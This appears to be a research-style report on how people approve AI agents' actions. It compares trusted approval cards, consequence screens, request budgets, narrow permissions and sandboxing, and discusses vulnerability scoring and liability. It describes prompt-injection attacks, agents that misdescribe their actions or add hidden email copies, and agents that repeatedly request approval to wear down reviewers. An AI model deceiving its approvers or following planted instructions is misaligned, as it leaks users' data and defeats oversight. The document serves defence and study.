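An agent's description of what it is about to do can be false, so it is safer to have trusted software write the description from the action itself. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, compares this to a hardware wallet, a small device for approving cryptocurrency payments. The device shows each payment on its own screen because malware may control what the computer displays. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply another safeguard to agents, taken from European payment rules. Under those rules, the code that approves an online payment works only for the amount and payee the customer saw.

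Kodathala and colleagues combined both ideas in a system called ASU. With ASU, Dana's agent couldn't send mail directly and would have to submit each email to a gateway, a program that runs on a separate machine and controls her mail account. The gateway turns the submission into a standard record of the recipients, subject, text and attachments, and rejects any field it doesn't recognise. It builds a card from that record and shows it on Dana's phone. The card's title lists every recipient, and the agent's explanation stays collapsed in a box marked as untrusted. If the agent tried to leak the rival bids, Dana would see two competitors' prices in a message to a third supplier.

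Emails are fairly easy to describe, but commands are much harder, because a short command can start a program that does almost anything. Weng's prototype names a danger if it finds one and otherwise clears only commands it can positively identify as harmless. It labels the rest "uninspectable" and asks the user. Weng ran it on two public collections, one of 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary programs and one of 28,798 examples of normal use:

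| What the prototype did | Misuse | Normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Named a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Asked, but couldn't explain the command | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Let the command run without asking | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype caught 90% of the misuse, but mostly by reporting that it could not interpret the command. It reported this even more often for normal commands, so a developer would soon learn to click past it. Every misuse that got through used a program on the prototype's trusted list. A longer list would mean fewer prompts but let more misuse through. The evaluation had no human participants, and Weng assumed a secure channel to the user instead of building one. It may work better to run commands like these in isolation and report their effects, as *Shall We Approve?* proposes.

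Kodathala and colleagues tested their card on 15 language models acting as approvers. The models judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests, once from the agent's description alone and once from the card. In one attack, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the request when they saw only the agent's description, which left out the copy, but refused it when they saw the card.

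The share of all attacks that the models refused rose from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests on the card, compared with none from the description. Most of these refusals happened only because the test card showed placeholder text where a real message would have been. Without them, the figure would be about 2%.

The researchers also replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack, using simulated approvers and an agent that lied about its actions. When the approver compared what it saw with the task, 54% of attacks succeeded if it saw the agent's description and 3% if it saw the card. An approver programmed to believe the agent's explanation let 54% of attacks through with the card, but 5% once the researchers removed the explanation.

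The language models did equally well with or without the explanation. People may do worse with it, since participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiments often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. Leaving out the agent's explanation seems sensible until someone tests the card on people.

### Running exactly what the person approved

After Dana approves the card, her phone signs a fingerprint of the record together with an identifier for that one request. The gateway checks the signature, sends the email it stored earlier and marks the approval as used. If the agent submits a changed version, the fingerprint no longer matches and the gateway does not send it.

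Many tools for building agents don't ensure that the action they run is the one a person approved. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten of these tools and were able to test for this in eight approval mechanisms. Three ran only what the person had approved. One did so unless somebody altered its stored records. In the other four, the action could change between approval and execution. The audit covered default features, and a careful developer could close several of the gaps.

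In scripted tests with a fairly attentive simulated reviewer, attacks that acted after the approval always succeeded when the approval covered a whole session, but none succeeded against ASU.

The researchers also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols for flaws, to prove that ASU runs an action only if the person approved it. The proof assumes that the person decides from the trusted part of the card, that only the phone's owner can register the phone, and that the page displaying the card is honest. When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The proof therefore ties the email to Dana's approval, but it can't show that she read the card.

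In the experiments, approving on a phone gave the same result as approving on a trusted card on the agent's own computer in 137 of 140 comparisons. An unrelated feature explained the other three. But the simulated attacker never controlled the computer's screen. A phone makes more sense when malware might control the screen, or when a company needs a signed record of who approved what.

A secure link is less useful when the approval itself is too broad. *Approval Laundering* (2026) describes a token that ties an approval to a particular grant, and tests it by replaying 118 runs of coding agents. The token prevented misuse of an approval through delegation and, in a constructed test, stopped an approval from carrying over into another session. It didn't fix mismatches between the scope or details of an approval and what the agent then ran.

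### Asking about the whole sequence

Dana could approve exactly what a truthful card shows and still cause harm if the danger lies in earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

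To catch this, the system records every tool call and tracks where each file came from. A new file inherits the history of everything the agent read to write it, even if the agent copied only part of that material. Before a risky action, the system compares this history with the user's original instruction. It then classes the action as allowed, a violation, or, if records are missing, unknown.

The approval screen shows the original instruction word for word, the exact action and a sentence about their combined effect. In the example, this sentence states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the records behind it. The user has to decide whether the action breaks the instruction, because the screen doesn't give a verdict.

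Hossain and colleagues tested this on their 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four designs. The conventional prompt described earlier was the simplest:

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
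| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging the same facts around the consequence probably helped too, but the evidence is weaker. After adjustment, this arrangement did 7.9 percentage points better than the full log, with a plausible range from 20 points better to four points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either design.

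Even with the best approval screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, though the experiment gave them good reason to expect trouble. The software did better when it blocked violations and unknown cases without asking anyone. Two small open models were each tested in 120 runs with planted instructions, and the share of runs that ended in an unauthorised effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one model and from 48.3% to 5.8% for the other. It makes sense to let the software block clear violations and to ask a person about the unknown cases, with a note on what is missing.

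### Limiting how often an agent can ask

An attacker who controls an agent can keep asking until the person makes a mistake. Suppose Dana catches 95% of bad requests and judges each one independently. The chance that she catches all of 20 bad requests is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. With two requests, it would be just under 10%.

Twenty requests is realistic, since five of the seven tools that Kodathala and colleagues could test in their audit let the model raise 20 in a single turn, and none of the seven limited repeated requests. ASU shows one request at a time, merges identical ones and locks the agent out after three refusals. With a simulated reviewer, these limits cut the success rate of repeated requests from 100% to between 45% and 60%. A reviewer who misses one bad request in five would approve at least one of three about 49% of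 the time, so three attempts are enough to produce a rate in that range.

A stricter limit is an approval budget, where the software refuses every further request after a set number in one task. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated this with an attacker in full control of the agent. The simulated reviewer caught at most 90% of bad requests and did worse as requests accumulated. With no protection besides this reviewer and software that flagged contact with untrusted content, the results were:

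| Requests allowed per task | Attacks that caused severe harm | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |

A budget of two approvals seems to work well here, preventing most of the severe harm while hardly interfering with ordinary work. But the result depends on the assumed reviewer. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and with reviewers like them, even a budget of one would let through 86% of attacks. Some legitimate tasks also need more than two approvals, so a company would have to set the budget by type of task.

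The simulation also included a monitor, a program with fixed rules that allowed only the actions each task needed. With the monitor in place, no attack caused severe harm, whatever the budget. The researchers conclude that the monitor should provide the guarantee, with the person as an additional check.

### Choosing what to ask about

Cutting the number of requests may not be enough to make people judge the rest better. Yan compared 34 people who had to approve or deny each of an assistant's 18 actions with 44 others for whom a model let eight harmless actions through and left ten for them to decide, including all seven unwanted ones. People refused 59.6% of the unwanted actions when they saw 18 requests and 53.9% when they saw ten. The session lasted about 11 minutes, which is probably too short for approval fatigue to set in, so fewer requests could still help over a working day.

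The 35 people who had set their own rules did worse, although they saw only 10.9 requests on average. They and their rules stopped 39.6% of the unwanted actions. Most of the rules were "ask", and people approved two thirds of the unwanted actions the assistant asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later instead of assigning everyone at random, and can't say why its members approved so much. But unwanted actions went ahead mainly because people approved them when asked. Only 15 of the 148 that went ahead did so under an "allow" rule.

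A "never" rule would sometimes have blocked nothing that people wanted. Every attempt to read private data in the experiment was unwanted, yet only ten of the 35 people ruled it out in advance. When they set their rules, they couldn't have known that every attempt would be unwanted. Yan suggests showing people examples of the requests that an "ask" rule would produce.

Software can also ask for approval only for particular kinds of action. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a reviewer who tires over ten tasks. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the agent asked about everything, 62% when it asked about nothing, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the attacks that succeeded under the selective policy used actions the agent no longer had to ask about. Asking about fewer actions therefore tires the reviewer less but leaves the other actions unchecked. This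 trade-off matters more than the exact figures, which depend on the researchers' assumption about how quickly the reviewer tires.

Another reasonable test is whether someone can undo the action. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners already consider this. For a reversible action, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. That would suit a calendar change better than an email, because Dana can't take back prices that a rival has already read.

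### Narrow permissions

A user who is tired of prompts often clicks "always allow", which can permit far more than they intended. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that offers narrower choices. Dana could allow emails to one supplier with attachments from one folder, and the agent would have to ask again before writing to anyone else or attaching a file from another folder.

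ConLeash describes each action by what it reads, where the result goes, how sensitive the data is and what the action changes. An action runs without a new prompt if it stays within the limits of an earlier approval on all four. Users can also state prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending a tax form to anyone, and later approvals can't override them.

In a study of 16 people, participants chose "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the usual prompt. ConLeash's approvals were narrower, so participants could reuse them more often without granting unlimited permission, and 41.9% of actions ran without a new prompt. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash. The system correctly applied 45 of the 48 prohibitions participants wrote, but failed on a few vague ones, such as an instruction not to touch someone's photos.

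The study measured which options people chose but doesn't report how often they refused a harmful action. When the researchers replayed 50 real work sessions, ConLeash caught 278 of 291 actions that went beyond an earlier approval. That is a high rate, but the researchers labeled the actions using ConLeash's own definition of going beyond an approval.

Reusable approvals also make a careless answer more harmful. ASU lets users tick "allow similar", which permits later actions to the same recipients. In simulations where an agent tried to extend an approval to a new recipient, this option cut the attack success rate from 20% to zero when the reviewer was attentive, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the reviewer was careless, because one careless click also covered later actions.

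### Sandboxes and separation

The measures that need the fewest approvals limit what the agent can do. A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files a program can change and which sites it can contact. The agent can work within those limits without asking, and most actions in OpenAI's example fell within them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in the company's own use.

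A sandbox doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack, but its designers have to get the limits right. Anthropic writes that it has put the most effort into containment, which includes sandboxes and virtual machines, and that many of its most surprising security failures occurred there. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), some of these failures involved outgoing connections that the rules allowed. EchoLeak also used an approved service to get data out of Copilot.

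Another approach is to avoid giving an agent a dangerous combination of abilities. Meta calls its version the Agents Rule of Two. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these abilities in one session:

- reading untrusted content
- reaching private data or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside

When Dana's agent compares bids, it reads outsiders' text and confidential prices, so it shouldn't be able to send mail. She could write to suppliers in a new session that doesn't include the bids. That session would also have to exclude the agent's memory, because planted text can survive in memory.

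Separation can block an attack even when the model falls for it. Aljumaily and colleagues ran two small open models behind the monitor that allowed only what each task needed. The models attempted what the attacker wanted in 64% and 84% of attacks, but the monitor let through only 1.3% and 7.7%. All of the successful attacks came from one task, in which the agent wrote a false status report with a tool the task needed. Separation wouldn't fully protect Dana either, because an agent that can't send mail can still recommend the wrong chair.

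### What these measures cost

The evaluations used different tasks, so the costs are only roughly comparable. The table includes CaMeL, a separation design that works out the steps from the user's request and checks each tool call against fixed rules.

| Measure | Tested on people? | Delay | Setup | Lost usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted card tied to the action (ASU) | No | About 7 ms, plus reading time | Gateway, registered phone, definition of each tool | None in 97 simulated tasks |
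| Consequence screen | Yes, 80 people across four designs | 17 s more per decision than a short prompt | Trusted record of every tool call | 6 points fewer safe requests approved |
| Budget of one or two requests | No | None per request | A limit for each type of task | 0.1 to 4.1 points fewer tasks completed |
| Narrow permissions (ConLeash) | Yes, 16 people | 4.7 s per action, less with stored results | Builds up from the user's answers | Under 2% of permitted actions prompted again |
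| Rules set in advance | Yes, 35 of Yan's 113 people | No reliable saving in total time | Four rules | Little sign of lost work |
| Sandbox | No comparable experiment | No approval wait inside the limits | Extra packages on Linux | Work outside the limits still needs permission |
| Separation (CaMeL) | No | Not given | Rules for tool calls | 77% of tasks solved, against 84% without it |

A sandbox can need little setup. Anthropic lists two packages that Linux users need to install for Claude Code's version. ASU takes much more work, because a company has to run a separate gateway and describe every tool to it. That work would be hard to justify for Marek's label program but reasonable for an agent that can pay invoices.

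The trusted card had some of the best results, but nobody has tested it on people. Of these designs, only the consequence screen has been tested for how often people approve requests that planted text could produce, and its advantage over a full log is uncertain. Yan's experiment had no attacker, and the trial of ConLeash mainly showed which permissions people preferred.

The human tests also show how long careful approval takes. At 33 seconds each, 100 consequence screens would take Dana about 55 minutes a day, while three would take less than two minutes. Detailed approvals are therefore practical only after sandboxes, narrow permissions and separation have removed most of the requests. Dana could then read a full card for each of the few messages she wants to send.

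## How do incident records and rules treat the person's click?

If Dana approves a harmful email anyway, people outside her company may have to interpret her click. Analysts rate how serious the flaw was, database maintainers record what happened, and the agent's developer decides whether its product was at fault.

### User interaction in a severity score

EchoLeak's score of 9.3 comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0-to-10 scale for software flaws. The score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much harm could result. An attack that requires someone other than the attacker to act is harder to carry out, so it scores lower.

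The current edition, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), comes from the US non-profit that owns the system. It gives user interaction one of three values:

- None: the attack works without any person except the attacker.
- Passive: the user does something limited and involuntary, such as visiting a web page that an attacker has altered, and doesn't override any protection.
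- Active: the user deliberately does something specific with the attacker's material, or accepts or dismisses a prompt or warning.

FIRST's examples concern ordinary software, so applying them to agents takes some judgement:

| What starts the attack | Closest value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cline's triage agent reads a new issue | None | The outsider starts the agent by opening the issue |
| Dana asks when her chairs will arrive | Passive | She uses the assistant normally and doesn't know about the planted email |
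| Marek assigns a stranger's bug report | Passive or active | He deliberately chooses the stranger's text but overrides no warning |
| Dana approves a permission prompt | Active | The definition includes accepting prompts |

EchoLeak's scores use the older version 3.1, which records user interaction only as "none" or "required". Microsoft's score, listed by Lutra Security, and the lower score of 7.5, listed by Intruder, both use "none", even though the attack could not work until an employee asked a question.

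The choice matters because version 3.1 calculates ease of attack by multiplying 8.22 by four numbers, one of which is 0.85 if no interaction is needed and 0.62 if it is. For EchoLeak, this gives 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9, which would drop to about 2.8 if the last number were 0.62. With everything else the same, Microsoft's score would fall from 9.3 (critical) to 8.2 (high), and the other score from 7.5 (high) to 6.5 (medium).

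"None" is still a reasonable choice. People who have Copilot ask it questions all day, so an attacker who needs a user to ask one hardly has to wait. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also judged that attackers could automate the attack, according to GCVE (2025). But "Passive" in version 4.0 describes the case better, because anyone who reads only the score would conclude from "None" that no user had to do anything.

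Analysts can also disagree about whether the same flaw requires user interaction. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/10/2026* (2026) lists a flaw that Microsoft recorded as requiring it, while the analyst at the US National Vulnerability Database recorded that it did not. The listing doesn't identify this as an AI flaw, so the disagreement isn't specific to agents.

### What the score misses when the user acts correctly

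CVSS can record much of what makes these attacks serious, including that a stranger with no account can attack from anywhere and that the victim's private data is at risk. But it has no field for what the person could have known.

The "active" value therefore covers both someone who ignores a clear warning and someone who approves a request that looks harmless. Finite State, a security company, read a preview of version 4.0 differently. It took "passive" to mean activity that a savvy user couldn't spot and avoid, and "active" to mean steps where training and warnings can help. Dana's approval would be passive by that test if the prompt showed only the agent's request to write to a supplier, but it is active under FIRST's published definition because she accepted a prompt.

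The lower score for an active step is also justified only if needing the user's approval makes an attack much harder. That is doubtful for permission prompts, since Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands they saw. A company that uses CVSS to decide what to fix first could put off fixing a flaw because the attack needs approval, even though its staff would probably approve it.

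Some harm hardly shows up in a CVSS score, which measures damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) argues that CVSS needs adapting because an agent can produce harmful output while remaining technically secure. If planted text leads Dana's agent to recommend the wrong chair, her company buys it even though no secret has leaked and no system has broken.

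### How much planted text is on the web

A severity score doesn't show how often anyone exploits a flaw. Most evidence on frequency comes from the public web, which researchers can search without access to anyone's mail.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for phrases typical of prompt injection. They added pages from two services that scan the internet for connected machines. After checking 31,206 matches, they confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages. In the archive alone, about one page in 124,000 contained a planted instruction.

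Few of these instructions were attempts to rob a user:

| Apparent purpose | Planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain confidential data | 13 |

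Some instructions had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than 15,387. Of the 13 instructions aimed at confidential data, nine targeted the AI system's own standing instructions and four targeted other secrets.

More than three quarters of the planted instructions were in a site's own content rather than in visitors' posts. Many site owners were evidently trying to keep automated collectors away. The total is a poor measure of how many people were involved, because 54 reused templates account for 95% of the instructions.

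Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a small number of attempts at data theft or destruction, most of which looked like experiments by individual site owners. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the increase could be a few pages or many.

Both searches began with known phrases, so they would probably have missed messages like the EchoLeak email, which read like normal business correspondence. They also couldn't cover private mail, and Google's archive leaves out most social media. The figures help show what people openly plant on websites, but they don't reliably indicate what arrives in Dana's inbox.

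For messages, the closest measurement is Microsoft's count of promotional instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, based on links in email traffic. Over 60 days, Microsoft found such instructions from 31 companies, all real businesses, including one security vendor. It doesn't report how many links it examined, so this isn't a rate either.

### Attempts, demonstrations and successes

Planting text is only the first of an attack's four stages. The agent must also read the text, follow it and have the access to do harm. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed planted web instructions at most 8% of the time, a rate reached by smaller models reading a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

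Reports on real attempts can sound as if the attempts worked. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes prompt injection as "being actively weaponized". The phrase is a fair description of what people are attempting. One scam advertisement contained text meant to get an AI reviewer to approve it, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text worked on a deployed reviewer.

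Unit 42 also rates severity by what an instruction's author wanted. It therefore rates a web page that tells any visiting agent to delete a database as "critical", although Google found a similar instruction and considers it unlikely to succeed. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found instructions for agents to make payments. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint thought shared templates suggested organised tools.

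Demonstrations are a different kind of evidence, because researchers attack a product themselves to show that it can be done. They are common; in July 2026, Constantin counted four teams that had broken AI agents in four ways within ten days. Incident databases often list demonstrations beside real attacks, as the OECD's monitor did with the 0DIN demonstration.

PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD*, an entry in a security vendor's incident database, covers demonstrations at the Black Hat conference in August. The entry reports that nobody had confirmed active attacks, yet it scores the case 7.5 out of 10. Whether attackers are using a flaw counts for only 15% of that score, so a zero for that part would still leave a total of 6.7.

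Databases can introduce errors. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives the number of companies involved as over 50, but Microsoft had found over 50 prompts from 31 companies. Counting database entries is therefore a bad way to estimate how often agents harm people.

Confirmed successes are much rarer. Cline is the clearest real case described here. That attack started without a maintainer's click, and the link between the planted issue and the stolen credentials is still an inference, though a strong one. CISA's entry for EchoLeak lists exploitation as "none". The public record therefore contains many attempts and demonstrations but very few known victims. However, an attack that leaves little evidence could have victims nobody knows about.

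### Why nobody writes down the triggering step

Web searches for attack text find it before anyone's agent has acted on it, so there is no triggering step to record. Vulnerability databases describe what could happen to any user, so they have no place to record what a particular employee asked an agent to do.

After a real attack, investigators would need to link the harmful action to the earlier request and to the document the agent read in between. Many organisations don't keep the necessary records. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* quotes Microsoft as saying that prompt abuse can leave "little or no obvious trace" without proper logging. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers kept or examined records of what their agents had done.

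The person may not remember the step either, because it was ordinary. In Microsoft's example, an imaginary finance chief clicks a summary button, and the assistant stores an instruction from it. Weeks later, the assistant gives the finance chief a biased recommendation. An investigator who asked what the finance chief did on the day of the recommendation would not learn about the click.

Even a careful incident report may have no field for what a person did or what the software had told them. PointGuard AI scores only the importance of the affected assets, how far the problem could spread, whether attackers are using it, the role of suppliers, and business damage. Its advice on logging is better. It recommends keeping the original input, the model's decision, the proposed action, the result of any authorisation and the final action. If the log also kept the exact text of the approval screen,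 an investigator could see whether Dana had knowingly approved the leak or had seen only a supplier's name.

### Who is responsible for an approved action?

Developers' policies often rate a flaw as less serious if the attack needs a step from the user, or shift some of the responsibility to the user. Microsoft's November 2024 severity classification for AI systems rates a prompt injection as "Critical" if it can steal another user's data or act on their behalf with no user interaction. The same attack is only "Important" if it needs "one or more clicks". If the attacker can only influence what the model produces, Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately. A steered recommendation to Dana would presumably be in this last category.

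Microsoft describes the table as a guideline and also considers how easy an attack is. That may explain why it rated SearchLeak critical even though the victim had to click a link. Under this policy, a flaw that needs a click still counts as a security flaw that Microsoft may have to fix.

Other companies' statements go further. Anthropic's guidance makes users responsible for checking commands before approving them, and GitHub called the attack that reached its Copilot agent through an assigned issue a known architectural limitation. GitHub does at least say that its approvals for an agent's changes to issues aren't a security control, which warns maintainers not to rely on them.

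Developers can reasonably argue that they aren't responsible for actions the user approves. People sometimes want an agent to delete a folder or send a confidential file, and only they can say when they do. If a prompt truthfully shows the command and the user approves it, the software has worked as the developer promised. A developer that guaranteed the safety of every approved action would have to forbid a lot of legitimate work.

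The objection is that people can consent only to what they know about. Microsoft makes this point about the summary buttons, whose instructions enter an assistant's memory "without clear user awareness or informed consent". Every victim clicked the button, but what they executed wasn't what its label offered. Microsoft's report still files the click under a standard category called "User Execution".

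The objection is strongest when the prompt leaves out important information. When Marek says he trusts a folder, he may activate permissions he has never seen. Treating his answer as consent to all of them gives it a meaning he had no practical way to know. The developer has a much stronger case if the prompt showed the recipient, the full message and the two rival prices, and Dana sent the message anyway.

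Even when a prompt is truthful, a developer that has measured how often people approve dangerous commands knows that the prompt will usually fail, and it can change the product in ways that Dana can't. It seems fair to hold users responsible for choices they could understand, and to expect developers to provide other protection where they know most people will choose badly.

If a developer decides that an attack is the user's responsibility, it may not publish an advisory, and the attack may never get an entry or a score in public records of flaws. None of the three companies in the Comment and Control case published an advisory. These records can therefore leave out the cases in which a person's approval is in dispute.

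### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the system.

Article 14 puts part of the duty on the company that builds the system. Adding an approve button wouldn't satisfy that duty if the person pressing the button couldn't understand what the system was doing. But awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Article 14 also sets no maximum miss rate for the reviewer.

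The article applies only to high-risk uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring, some decisions in education and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. It would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants. Such agents are real targets, since Khodayari and colleagues found 48 planted instructions promoting job candidates. Dana's purchasing agent and Marek's coding agent would generally fall outside the article.

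The obligation was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### A US proposal on developers' liability

The draft US SAFE AI Act instead addresses who pays for the harm. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

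In Dana's case, the third parties would be the two honest bidders whose prices leaked. They approved nothing and had no say in how her company used its agent, so a rule that lets them claim against the developer has some appeal. Such a rule would also give developers a financial reason to build protections that don't depend on Dana.

Much would depend on what "unintended" means. The developer didn't intend the leak, but the dishonest bidder did, and Dana may have clicked approve. If her click made the action intended, developers could protect themselves by asking for more approvals, including ones nobody reads. A court would have to look at what the prompt told her, and the company would need to have kept a copy of the prompt.
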